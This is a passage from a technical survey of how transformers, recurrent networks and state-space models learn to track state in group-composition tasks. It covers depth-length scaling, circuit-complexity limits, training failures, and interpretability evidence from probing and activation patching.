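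Transformers can learn some counting tasks in a way that works on longer inputs. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained transformers to decide whether a list contains more ones than zeros. Some networks trained on lists of up to 32 bits were still accurate at 256. Attention computes averages, and a list has more ones than zeros when its average is above one half. Computing parity from a count requires the exact total, because an error of one always changes the answer.

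Liu and colleagues also withheld some of the labels, the correct states that training compares with the network's output. As they lowered the probability of revealing each label, transformers got much worse at S5 but still learned parity. The LSTM learned both tasks at every probability they tried. Less informative labels did little harm as long as every position had one. On sequences of 40 permutations of five objects, a 16-layer transformer trained on labels that gave only the object in first place predicted that object with 99.6% accuracy.

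Liu and colleagues fixed the failures on longer lists and unusual counts by having the transformer write down the state after each input and biasing its attention towards nearby positions. The network then only had to compute each state from the last one. Writing the states did not help with longer lists by itself, because a network can keep counting without using them. With both changes, the transformer matched the LSTM, but it needed one forward pass per input and lost the speed of a shallow computation.

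### How many updates a given depth can track

He and colleagues looked for the sequence length at which transformers of different depths stop working. They trained transformers with two, four and eight layers to multiply uniformly random elements of A5 without writing any steps, using the correct running product at each position as a label. For most settings, they trained three networks with different random starting weights.

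Accuracy on the final product had collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 elements with four, while networks with eight layers still reached 88.6% at 64 elements. He and colleagues also measured the tracked prefix, the longest initial part of the sequence in which the network is right at least 90% of the time at every position. Its length levelled off at a value that depended on the number of layers.

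| Layers | Updates that merging pairs can cover | Tracked prefix on A5 | Average merging factor per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | about 8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 16 | about 30 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 256 | about 110 | 1.8 |

The last column gives the average number of blocks that each layer would have to merge into one to cover the tracked prefix. The shallow networks tracked more elements than merging pairs of blocks allows, so they must have combined more than two at a time. The eight-layer networks covered less than half of what eight rounds of pairwise merging could, probably because they did not use all their layers for merging or merged imperfectly. Results also varied somewhat between runs, since a network that tracks 110 elements should get the 64th right more than 88.6% of the time.

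In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal measured the relationship between depth and length on the same group with much more data. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 elements. For each network, they found the last position n at which it was at least 95% accurate, and kept the best network at each depth d. The results were close to the line

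d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

Every doubling of the length therefore took about five more layers. On this line, six layers are enough for about 23 elements and 24 layers for about 310. The pairwise method predicts this logarithmic growth, although an ideal construction needs only one extra layer per doubling. The paper's own constructions, which make more realistic assumptions about transformers, need four or eight.

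They also kept the depth at six and varied the width w from 128 to 1,024. Here the fit was

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7

Doubling the width added only about seven elements. If the formula held far outside the tested range, a six-layer network would need a width of several hundred trillion to match the 24-layer one. The formula is based on only four widths, but it agrees with the theory that making up for fewer layers takes a very large increase in width. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) found the same in simpler networks, which had two layers and no attention. They learned to multiply group elements perfectly, but the number of units they needed grew exponentially with sequence length.

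The two sets of results on A5 differ on how many elements a network of a given depth can track. For eight layers, Merrill and Sabharwal's line gives about 31, but the eight-layer networks of He and colleagues, which had the same width of 512, tracked about 110, even though they were trained on a few million sequences instead of 100 million. He and colleagues used a slightly lower threshold, 90%, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

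One difference is that He and colleagues trained a separate network for each length. This may matter a lot because Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. Training on one length did little to improve performance on the others and sometimes made it worse. The number of layers a task seems to need therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the task.

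### A solvable task that networks fail to learn

According to He and colleagues, performance collapses on A5 because one forward pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps. Deeper networks track longer prefixes, which supports this explanation. But the same networks also have trouble with a solvable group of the same size, which they should not if the limit on sequential steps were the only cause.

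The control task was A4 × C5, whose ceiling is 1. Liu and colleagues' construction handles A4 in four layers, and the network can add up the C5 part at the same time. Yet trained four-layer networks got only a quarter of the products right at length 128, the same accuracy they would get by computing the commutative part and guessing the rest. In six repetitions by He and colleagues at lengths 64 and 128, accuracy was always between 24.9% and 25.1%.

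At these lengths, merging pairs would take six or seven layers. A four-layer network could therefore solve the task only with the constant-depth solution, which training did not find. Training did find a constant-depth solution for addition modulo 60, where a single round of counting is enough.

An experimenter who saw only these accuracies, and not the proofs, would probably conclude that A4 × C5 is a serial task. The failure on A5 is just as inconclusive on its own, because the theorem gives no length at which a network must fail. A four-layer network that fails at 64 elements may have too few layers, or training may have failed as it did on A4 × C5.

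A transformer can fail to learn even S3, the smallest noncommutative group. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, the transformer fitted its training sequences but failed on new ones. Liu and colleagues' transformers solved S3 with five layers, so the task itself cannot explain the failure. They drew new sequences throughout training, and the amount of data is a plausible reason for the difference. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that as the number of states and the sequence length increase, the amount of training data needed grows much faster for transformers than for recurrent networks.

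Adding depth may not solve the problem either. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a speculative paper with one relevant experiment, reports that transformers with two and six layers got at most 14.4% of S5 sequences of length 40 completely right, even though they had trained on sequences that long. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, did no better. A version that ran its layers once for each input in the sequence still made errors, although it had enough depth to follow the updates one at a time.

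### Why training misses solutions that exist

Whether a network learns depends heavily on how many labels it receives. When He and colleagues trained networks with only the final answer as a label, the networks learned nothing on any of the four groups tested. They failed even at adding eight numbers modulo 60, which networks with a label at every position learned. On parity, networks trained on only the final answer reached 66% accuracy at length 8 and 50% on longer lists. With a label at every position, 15 of 18 networks reached at least 99.7%, and the other three stayed at 50%.

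The S5 experiments show the same effect. He and colleagues trained 27 networks with labels at every position on sequences of 16 to 128 elements, and 21 of them learned to tell whether the product is odd. Networks trained with a label only for the final product did not, even after 120,000 training steps instead of the usual 6,000 to 10,000. They also failed when they had to predict only whether the product was odd.

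Altabaa and colleagues found that four-layer transformers could not fit even their training data on parity. With lists of eight bits and 65,536 training examples, training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1%. The network clearly had the capacity to represent the answer, since there are only 256 such lists and a small lookup table would have been enough.

Parity is hard to learn because a network that uses only seven of eight bits does no better on random lists than one that ignores them all. Labels at every position make parity easier to learn. The first state depends on one bit, the second on two, and so on, so a network can learn the short cases first.

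Altabaa and colleagues favour a related explanation based on sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped. Parity is an extreme case, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Earlier theoretical work showed that transformers can compute highly sensitive functions only with weights so finely tuned that small changes spoil the result. Training is therefore unlikely to find those weights.

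*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) concludes that transformers cannot learn parity once the inputs are long enough. It proves that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly has many inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs. The proof covers only sufficiently long inputs, so it is compatible with Liu and colleagues' success at length 100.

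Altabaa and colleagues also tested how well several theories predict what small transformers learn. They trained transformers on 19 tasks, with input sizes from 8 to 256. Of these tasks, 17 are in TC0, so the circuit bound does not rule them out, but the networks learned only 8 of the 17 at the largest size. The networks could follow one pointer at every size tested. They could follow two pointers only in lists of length 8 and could not follow three at any size tested, even though following any fixed number of pointers has a constant-depth solution.

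Predictions that a task would be hard were right more often, but the networks sometimes failed for a different reason than the predicted one. They failed at graph reachability, as the circuit bound predicts for large graphs, but they failed even on graphs with eight nodes, where three rounds of doubling are enough to find every path. They also failed at the much simpler task of checking whether a graph contains a particular link, until Altabaa and colleagues gave them a label for every link instead of a single answer.

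There is still no general theory of which tasks transformers can learn. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) calls the question "wide open" for formal languages. Its positive results are for very simple languages, such as the set of strings that contain a certain symbol.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that, for long compositions, there can be a large gap between what a transformer can represent and what it can learn. The task is to compose k permutations of N objects in a way that depends on hidden permutations, which the network must infer from examples. A transformer with about log k layers can represent the solution. But a polynomial-time learner that is trained only on final answers and works from averages over the data, as gradient-based training largely does, needs a number of examples that grows as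 N to a power proportional to k. Doubling k can therefore roughly square the amount of data required.

The paper also gives a training method for which the number of examples grows only polynomially in N and k. The network first learns to follow one step, then two, then four, and so on. In the solution, each layer covers twice as many steps as the layer before, so each stage of training trains the next layer. The network and the task are the same under both training methods, so even a proof that one kind of training fails does not show that a task lacks a shallow solution.

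## Training experiments with recurrent and state-space models

A transformer has to write down a state to pass it from one update to the next, but a recurrent network can carry it internally. So whether a model has to write out its steps to track five cups depends on its architecture as well as the task.

In a nonlinear recurrent network, such as the LSTM, a simple version of the update is

h_t = f(A h_{t−1} + B x_t)

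where h is the state vector, x is the input, A and B are matrices of learned weights, and f is a nonlinear function, for example one that keeps only the sign of each number. A single layer of this kind can follow any finite-state machine, including the five cups. Its drawback is speed. Because f comes between one step and the next, there is usually no short formula for the effect of two steps together, so a computer has to go through the inputs one at a time.

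A linear recurrence leaves out f:

h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t)

Each layer updates its state h to Ah + b, where the input determines the matrix A and the vector b. Applying (A₁, b₁) and then (A₂, b₂) is the same as applying the single update (A₂A₁, A₂b₁ + b₂), so a parallel scan can compute the states. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba stack several of these layers and put small nonlinear networks between them. These networks process each position separately, so they don't interfere with the scan.

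### Why S4 and Mamba share the transformer's limit

Some researchers expected state-space models to track state better than transformers because of their recurrent form. In 2024 Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba have the same TC0 limit. If the state starts at zero, writing out the recurrence gives

h_t = b_t + A_t b_{t−1} + A_t A_{t−1} b_{t−2} + ...

Threshold circuits can add many numbers at constant depth, so the difficulty is in multiplying the matrices. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so its products are powers of one matrix, which TC0 circuits can compute. Mamba's matrices change with the input, but they are diagonal, so multiplying them only requires multiplying ordinary numbers separately for each coordinate of the state. TC0 circuits can do that too. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number of such layers can track five cups through sequences of every length.

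The proof does not cover matrices that both change with the input and mix the coordinates. Every rearrangement of the cups can be written as such a matrix, so multiplying long sequences of these matrices is at least as hard as the five-cup task. Merrill and colleagues therefore built IDS4, a variant of S4 that computes a full matrix from each input. One IDS4 layer can represent any finite-state machine.

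"The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" reports training networks on A5, A4 × C5 and addition modulo 60, with sequences of up to about 20 elements, and measuring how many layers they needed to get more than 90% of sequences completely right. The nonlinear recurrent network and IDS4 needed only one layer. The state-space models S4 and Mamba, as well as the transformer, needed more layers as the A5 sequences grew. The same happened on A4 × C5, which is solvable, so the TC0 limit cannot be the whole explanation.

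### Which matrices can track which groups

Mamba's limits are much tighter than TC0. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) proved that it cannot even track the light switch on arbitrarily long inputs if its numbers have fixed precision. Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1. If each flip changes the state h to 0.5h + 1, for example, a run of flips gives 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, until rounding makes neighbouring states equal and the state no longer shows whether the number of flips is odd or even. With a multiplier of 1, the state can count the flips, but the count eventually exceeds the available precision. A multiplier of −1 solves the problem, because if each flip changes h to −h + 1, the state alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

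*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended this to non-diagonal matrices. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number λ for which the matrix turns some nonzero vector v into λv. With a fixed number of bits, a linear recurrence can track the switch only if a matrix in at least one layer has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. To count modulo 3, some matrix or product of matrices must have an eigenvalue that is not real. Repeated multiplication by a real number can alternate between two values but cannot cycle through three, whereas repeated rotation by 120 degrees can. The same condition holds for every modulus except powers of two, for which stacked layers can work like the cascade of light switches that counts modulo 4.

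Grazzi and colleagues also changed DeltaNet, a linear recurrence with the matrix

A = I − βkkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and k is a vector of length one. This matrix multiplies the part of the state that points along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest alone. In the original DeltaNet, β is between 0 and 1, so the matrix can only shrink that part. Allowing β to reach 2 makes reflections possible, and a reflection can swap two cups. With k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, for example, it exchanges the first two coordinates. One reflection per input is enough if every input is a single swap, but an arbitrary rearrangement of five cups can take four.

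Shakerinava and colleagues proved that, with diagonal complex matrices and a fixed number of bits, k layers can track a group if and only if it breaks down into commutative quotients in at most k stages. S3 and A4 therefore need two layers, the group S4 needs three, and no number of layers is enough for A5. Unlike the TC0 argument, this proof doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

One diagonal layer can't track a noncommutative group, even though the added term b can make the order of inputs matter. For example, doubling a number and then adding one differs from adding one and then doubling. Each input can only shrink a coordinate towards a point, stretch it away from one, shift it, or rotate it around a point. Shrinking gradually erases earlier information, and stretching or shifting eventually exceeds the available precision, so only rotations are useful for tracking a group. If two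 inputs rotate a coordinate around different points, some sequence of inputs produces a shift, which grows without limit when repeated. All the rotations must therefore share a centre, and rotations around the same centre commute.

Terzić and colleagues use matrices with one nonzero entry per column, which take little compute to combine, and multiply them by complex diagonal matrices. One layer with N coordinates can then track any machine with N states. For each input, the network mixes a small set of learned matrices and keeps only the largest entry in each column. Because the position of that entry can change abruptly, training uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradients.

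A more recent design, from Fujii and Yamakita's *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026), adds a reflection to Mamba-3, the 2026 version of Mamba. It uses the matrix dI − βkkᵀ, where the input determines the numbers d and β and the vector k. Two such matrices fail to commute exactly when both reflections are active and their vectors are neither parallel nor perpendicular. For example, swapping cups 1 and 2 does not commute with swapping cups 2 and 3, because the vectors for these swaps are not perpendicular. The vector for swapping cups 3 and 4 is perpendicular to the one for swapping cups 1 and 2, so those two swaps can be done in either order.

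Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, keep the state diagonal but make the update nonlinear. Their network, KLA, is based on the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Each coordinate has an estimate and a number λ for the confidence in it, which changes by the rule

λ_t = (αλ_{t−1} + β) / (γλ_{t−1} + δ)

The current input helps determine the four coefficients. Applying two such fractions in a row gives another fraction of the same form, whose coefficients come from multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices. A scan can therefore compute all the confidences and then the estimates.

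### What the trained networks learned

The results below are the best of several runs, except those for Mamba-3, which are averages over five. Accuracy means different things in different experiments, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Network | Task | Training length | Test length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba with negative multipliers (Grazzi and colleagues) | parity | up to 40 | 40 to 256 | 100%; original Mamba no better than guessing |
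| One-layer DeltaNet with reflections (Grazzi and colleagues) | S5, swaps only | 32 | beyond 32 | learned fully |
| DeltaNet with reflections (Grazzi and colleagues) | S5, all permutations | 32 | 30 | no sequence completely right |
| Two complex diagonal layers (Shakerinava and colleagues) | S3 and A4 | up to 60 | 100 to 1,000 | never above 90% |
| One sparse layer (Terzić and colleagues) | A5, 2 to 12 different inputs | up to 40 | up to 256 | 100% |
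| One sparse layer (Terzić and colleagues) | S5, 32 different inputs | up to 40 | up to 256 | 1.07% |
| KLA, one or two blocks (Shaj and colleagues) | A5 | protocol of Merrill and colleagues | same protocol | solved, which in that protocol means over 90% |
| Mamba-3 with a reflection, one block (Fujii and Yamakita) | S5, swaps of neighbours | up to 64 | 64; 128; 2,048 | 100%; 99.8%; 3.2% |

The number of reflections DeltaNet can apply per input explains why it learned single swaps but not arbitrary permutations. When Grazzi and colleagues spread each permutation over four tokens, a five-layer DeltaNet tracked about 50 permutations. The longer encoding gave the network four updates per permutation, so how an experimenter encodes a task can determine whether a network can solve it.

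Training may not find a solution even when the model has a suitable matrix. Two complex diagonal layers can carry out the two-stage solution for S3, but training from random weights did not find it. When Shakerinava and colleagues started training from weights close to that solution, the network learned the task and worked on sequences at least four times as long as those in training.

Their nonlinear recurrent network tracked S3 and A4 up to length 1,000 but failed on A5, which one layer can track in theory. Merrill and colleagues' recurrent network did learn A5, but on much shorter sequences. The sparse layer of Terzić and colleagues was perfect on S5 with eight different inputs but did no better than guessing with 32, which it can also represent. Failure to learn a non-solvable group is therefore weak evidence that an architecture can't compute it.

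Success at the training length is also weak evidence that a network has learned an exact update. The Mamba-3 variant's accuracy fell from 100% at 64 swaps to near chance at 2,048. One plausible cause is that its formula cannot produce an exact reflection, so each update shrinks the state slightly. A loss of 0.1% per update would leave 13% of the state's original magnitude after 2,048 updates. The network's position encoding also contributed. Without position encoding, accuracy was perfect up to 512 swaps and averaged 67% at 2,048. Ordinary Mamba-3 reached only 0.8% accuracy at 64 swaps with one block and 53% with four.

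Fujii and Yamakita also trained networks on a shell game. The network receives the coordinates of five identical cups but the ball's position only at the start, and must identify the cup hiding the ball at the end. After training with up to 16 swaps at irregular intervals, their network was always right for up to 48 swaps and 88% of the time at 128, where chance is 20%. A version of DeltaNet with four reflections per input was right only 22% of the time at 128. In a simpler game with regularly timed swaps, IDS4 averaged 28%, even though it had tracked S5 perfectly at length 64. It made mistakes even when no cups moved, so combining swaps was not its only difficulty.

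The sparse layer also works with ordinary sentences. Terzić and colleagues replaced the last layer of Qwen 2.5, a small language model, with one sparse layer and trained only that layer. Each input sentence, such as "I took the bus", stood for an update in A5. The model learned the task and handled longer sequences than those in training. With a diagonal layer instead, the model failed even at the training length.

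Shaj and colleagues conclude from the A5 result that KLA's nonlinear update lets it solve problems outside TC0. The result comes from short sequences, which can't establish this, and the update appears to have the same weakness as Mamba's. Its multipliers are all positive, so if one input repeats for long enough, the confidence and the estimate both settle to fixed values. A5 contains double swaps, which undo themselves when applied twice, so the correct state alternates when one of them repeats. With a fixed number of bits, KLA should therefore eventually fail to track the state, however many blocks it has.

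### A sequential rule that runs in logarithmic time

A one-layer linear recurrence can track A5 without taking one step per input. A scan computes the same states in a number of rounds that grows with log T, using the pairwise method with matrices instead of lists.

A state-space model usually processes a long text with a parallel scan during training and updates its state one token at a time when it generates text. The same trained weights can run either way, and the results are identical apart from rounding. The sequential update rule therefore doesn't determine the minimum time the computation takes.

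One layer can get past the TC0 limit because the scan inside it gets deeper as the input grows, even though the number of layers is fixed. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the products that track A5 need this growing depth. Mamba also runs on a scan, but its diagonal products could in principle be computed at constant depth.

KLA shows that nonlinearity alone does not prevent parallel computation either. A scan is practical when the combined effect of two updates can be described about as briefly as one update. No such description is known for a general nonlinear recurrent network, so it has to take T steps. But if the network has learned to track five cups exactly, its states correspond to the 120 arrangements of the cups. One could then replace its updates with lists and merge the lists in pairs, so even here the task itself does not require T steps.

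Assuming TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer must write intermediate results to solve the five-cup task on long enough sequences. A nonlinear recurrent network or a suitable state-space model can solve it without writing any.

### Withholding pairs of updates

A network might do well on longer sequences by memorising the effects of short patterns, such as one swap followed by another. In *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking*, Lee (2026) tests for this by removing particular pairs of neighbouring inputs from the training data and including them in every test sequence. A network that relies on memorised pairs should then fail.

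The task uses S3 × S3, which is like tracking two separate sets of three cups. Two of the four inputs act on the first set and the other two on the second. In training, one particular input for the first set never appears next to one particular input for the second, in either order. Lee trained a recurrent model on sequences of eight inputs and tested it at five lengths from 4,096 to 1,048,576. The model gave the correct final state in all 250 test sequences at every length. A standard nonlinear recurrent network (a GRU) and a state-space model scored close to chance.

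The test is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The withheld inputs act on different sets of cups, so they commute, and a network that tracks the two sets separately has nothing new to learn about the pair. S3 × S3 is also solvable, so the task has a constant-depth solution. The comparison with the other networks is not very informative either, because each received only 25 weight updates (five passes through 200 training sequences in batches of 40), whereas Terzić and colleagues used 100,000.

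The successful model also has the group's 36 elements built into its output stage, which picks the element closest to the final state. Lee does not disclose how the model represents that state internally, so outsiders can't judge how much of the group's structure it had to learn. Lee also reports a test on S5 but calls it preliminary and does not base the main claim on it.

A stronger version would use S5 and withhold pairs whose order matters, such as swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3. It could detect a transformer whose first layer has memorised blocks of inputs, which may be how Liu and colleagues' six-layer networks did so well on A5. But it could not distinguish a network that updates its state one input at a time from one that uses a scan, because both can combine the effects of single updates in orders that were absent from training.

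## Evidence from inside trained networks

A network's accuracy does not show which algorithm it uses, so researchers also examine its internal vectors and attention weights. The gridworld, the walk between two walls, is a convenient first case because its two-layer solution implies a specific attention pattern. In that solution, one layer counts the moves and a later layer finds the last visit to a wall.

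Liu and colleagues plotted the attention weights of a transformer that had learned this task and found both parts. One head in the first layer spreads its attention evenly over the earlier positions, which is how attention computes a count. In the fourth layer, one head attends to the most recent visit to the left wall, and another does the same for the right wall.

The plots show where the heads attend, but not whether the network's answers depend on those heads. Liu and colleagues could interpret only a few simple models, and they do not claim that the networks' solutions match those in their proofs. It therefore remained unclear how the networks tracked three, four or five cups.

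### Merging permutations, with or without parity

Li and colleagues studied this question on S3 and S5. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained it further on sequences of 100 random permutations, each labeled with the correct state after it.

They used two methods, probing and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity, such as the current arrangement of the cups, from a network's internal vectors at one layer. If it succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the network may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the network does. The researchers run the network on a sequence and on a corrupted copy with a different first permutation, which changes the final answer. During the corrupted run, they replace some of the internal vectors with those from the original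 run. If the output returns to the original answer, the replaced vectors carry information that the network uses.

Li and colleagues overwrote the first t positions at one layer and measured how large t had to be to change the network's answer. If a network merges permutations in pairs, the block starting with the first permutation doubles in length at each layer, and so does the required t. If a network processed one permutation per layer, the required t would grow by only one position per layer. A constant-depth method would carry the information to the end of a sequence of any length within the same few layers.

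On both S3 and S5, the required t grew roughly exponentially with depth, as did the length of the sequences whose final state a probe could read. Li and colleagues found no sign that any network worked through the permutations one by one, or that any used a constant-depth method for S3, although two rounds of counting would be enough for S3. Training on a solvable task can therefore produce a logarithmic-depth method. A 12-layer network has more than enough layers to use this method on sequences of length 100.

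Some of the networks merge whole permutations. Others first compute the parity of the result (whether the total number of swaps is odd or even) and then find the rest by merging. In these parity-first networks, the patching results depend on whether the corrupted answer has the same parity as the original. If it does, the required t doubles as usual. If it doesn't, information about the parity reaches the end of the sequence almost at once, around layers 3 to 5. Probes can also recover the parity from the early layers of these networks, but in the networks that merge whole permutations, they can recover it only at the last layer or not at all.

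Parity-first networks also have early attention heads that attend mainly to odd permutations, as they must to count them. Li and colleagues measured the share of sequence lengths at which a head gives odd permutations significantly more attention than even ones. On S3, the highest share for any head was 90% in a parity-first network and 3% in a network that merged whole permutations. On S5, the figures were 84% and 6%.

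In the parity-first S3 networks, the internal vectors for the six results formed a triangular prism, with the even results on one triangular face and the odd results on the other. The pairing of even and odd results across the two faces differed between training runs.

Two networks can learn different methods even if they differ only in the order of their training examples. Li and colleagues could influence which method a network learned by choosing what to train it on first. Networks first trained to predict parity became parity-first, while those first trained on artificial documents in which certain permutations tended to occur together learned to merge whole permutations. The networks that merged permutations generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Parity-first networks still got the parity right at lengths where they got the exact state wrong.

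Li and colleagues stress that these patterns are necessary signs of the two algorithms but don't prove that a network uses them. Patching shows when information from a distant position arrives, but not how a layer multiplies two permutations. A different algorithm with the same flow of information would give the same patching results.

### The right class and a guess within it

During training, the parity-first networks learned the parity of all 100 states before they learned the states themselves. Some networks never get past a stage like this, and what they learn in it is not always parity. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained four-layer transformers on sequences of 100 uniformly random elements from many groups, with a label at every position.

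On A4, the networks typically tracked the exact product for only about the first four elements. Over positions 17 to 100, one network gave the exact product 24.98% of the time, three times the 1/12 expected from guessing, but its answer was in the right coset of V4 99.96% of the time. V4 has three cosets of four elements each, which combine like addition modulo 3, so the network had learned to add modulo 3 and was guessing among the four elements of the coset.

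Its output probabilities support this. Only about 0.05% of the probability fell outside the correct class. Within the class, the probabilities differed from a uniform guess by 0.0002 bits on average, whereas identifying the correct member takes 2 bits. Linear probes on the last layer of three A4 networks identified the class more than 99.9% of the time, but the member only 24.85% of the time. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the probes alone don't prove that the networks lack the member's identity.

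The classes are the cosets of the subgroup generated by the commutators ghg⁻¹h⁻¹. They form the abelianization, the group's largest commutative quotient. If each class has f members, a random guess within the right class succeeds with probability 1/f. The table compares this prediction, which has no adjustable parameters, with the trained transformers' accuracy when their answer was in the right class. SL(2,3) is the group of 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 and entries modulo 3.

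| Group | Elements | Classes | Class size f | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetries of the square | 8 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 49.95–50.05% |
| S3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 33.33% | 33.32–33.39% |
| A4 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S4 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| S5 | 120 | 2 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |
| A5 | 60 | 1 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.68% |

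A4 and SL(2,3) have the same abelianization, addition modulo 3, but their class sizes differ, and the transformers' accuracy differs accordingly. Because A5 is simple and not commutative, its only class is the whole group, and the transformers did no better than guessing. The same rule explains why the four-layer networks of He and colleagues stopped improving at one-quarter accuracy on A4 × C5.

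Zhang and Li also checked the classes without specifying them in advance. For each of 41 saved transformers, they grouped the states for which the network gave similar output probabilities. In 38 cases, the groups were exactly the classes of the abelianization. The other three networks distinguished all the states.

Longer training barely changed the result. After five million training steps on S4, a network tracked the exact product for only nine elements. Beyond position 16, it identified the class 99.67% of the time, but only 8.28% of those answers were exact.

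Depth helps more. Zhang and Li trained networks with the Pythia-160M design from scratch on S3 and measured how many positions they could track with at least 98% accuracy. After 10,000 training steps, the median was 6.5 positions with three layers, 15 with seven and 39 with twelve. Most of these networks had learned to track parity far beyond the point where they lost the exact state. This fits the results of Li and colleagues if a transformer merges permutations as far as its depth and training allow, and uses counting beyond that.

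It is less clear why training stalls at this stage. In the A4 network, the part of the training signal that distinguishes members of the same class peaked at position 5 and was only 1.6% as strong at position 40. The signals from different examples mostly cancel. But when Zhang and Li altered the signals directly, the network did not track the exact product any further, so cancellation may not be the cause.

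### Scores that need no information about order

The abelianization is special because it contains everything that a network can always determine about a product of three or more elements without knowing their order. Zhang and Li prove this with the identity

xyz = xzy · (y⁻¹z⁻¹yz)

Swapping y and z changes the product only by a commutator. Any property that can be computed without knowing the order must therefore stay the same when the product is multiplied by any commutator, so it can depend only on the product's class. With just two permutations, the product's cycle structure can also be computed without knowing the order, because xy and yx always have the same cycle structure.

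A second theorem gives the best accuracy that a network can reach from the counts of the elements alone. If the inputs are uniformly random elements of a finite group, this accuracy C_t never increases with the sequence length t, and

0 ≤ C_t − 1/f ≤ (1 − 1/f) √((t + 3)/2^(t+1))

It approaches 1/f because a long random sequence contains many elements whose order affects the product. For example, g, h, g⁻¹, h⁻¹ multiply to a commutator, but the same elements in the order g, g⁻¹, h, h⁻¹ multiply to the identity. If the sequence is long enough, knowing only how many times each element appears leaves all members of the class almost equally likely.

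On short sequences, the counts reveal much more. The table gives the best possible accuracy for three groups, based on Zhang and Li's calculations.

| Group | Guessing baseline | 3 elements | 4 elements | 8 elements | 17 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 16.7% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 38.5% | 33.5% |
| A4 | 8.3% | 50.0% | 40.7% | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| S4 | 4.2% | 40.8% | 29.0% | 11.6% | 8.4% |

A network that gets 40% of three-element products in S4 right does almost ten times as well as guessing, but it may be ignoring the order of the elements. For a noncommutative task, experimenters should therefore compare accuracy with both the guessing baseline and the best score possible without using order, which is 1/f for long sequences.

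Researchers can also test directly whether order matters to a network by shuffling its inputs and comparing the outputs. Zhang and Li did this for 28 transformers on seven groups. They measured the change in the output probabilities on a scale from 0 for identical outputs to 1 bit for outputs with nothing in common. Beyond the initial part of the input that each network tracked exactly, the average change was between 0.0012 and 0.0163 bits. Within that part, shuffling had a strong effect, so the test can detect a network that uses order. Because the changes beyond that part were small but not zero, the networks may not ignore order completely there.

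Transformers can also stop at learning a finer quotient in which order matters. When Zhang and Li trained on S4 with only odd permutations as inputs, one network learned the quotient of S4 by V4, a copy of S3, and guessed among the four members of each class with 25.01% accuracy. In three networks that had learned noncommutative quotients, shuffling the inputs changed the predicted class probabilities by 0.24 to 0.54 bits, compared with at most 0.02 bits for the abelianization.

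### Counting that depends on order

A network whose output changes when the inputs are shuffled may still be counting. One example is a car on a circular road with four stops, where the only inputs are "drive one stop" and "turn round". These inputs generate the symmetry group of the square. The car's position and direction depend only on whether three counts are odd or even: the number of drives, the number of turns, and the number of drives at even positions in the sequence. "Drive, turn" puts the car one stop ahead of where it started, and "turn, drive" puts it one stop behind. The third count distinguishes the two sequences because the drive is at an even position only in the second.

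With these two inputs, three-layer transformers tracked the car with at least 99.9% accuracy over 100 inputs. Linear probes could read the running counts from the input to the last layer. Zhang and Li then replaced internal vectors with those from a second sequence, which differed from the first in one input at an odd position and one at an even position. When they replaced only the vectors at odd positions, the output changed as if only the odd-position input had changed, as the counting method predicts. In a follow-up test on two new networks, one met all 18 criteria fixed in advance and the other met 14.

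If "do nothing" is also an allowed input, a network cannot recover the missing information by adding up contributions from the individual inputs, each weighted by its position. Three networks trained with this extra input tracked the car for only 23 to 26 inputs. The choice of inputs can therefore matter as much as the choice of group, and a network can reach near-perfect accuracy on a noncommutative group by counting alone.

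Zhang and Li also found evidence of a two-round count, the kind of method that solves the three-cup task at constant depth. The state in this task is three integers, x, y and z, which start at zero. The input a adds 1 to x, and the input b adds 1 to y and adds the current x to z. Two more inputs undo these changes. The final z is 2 after aab but 0 after baa. A network can find z by first computing the value of x just before each b and then adding up these values.

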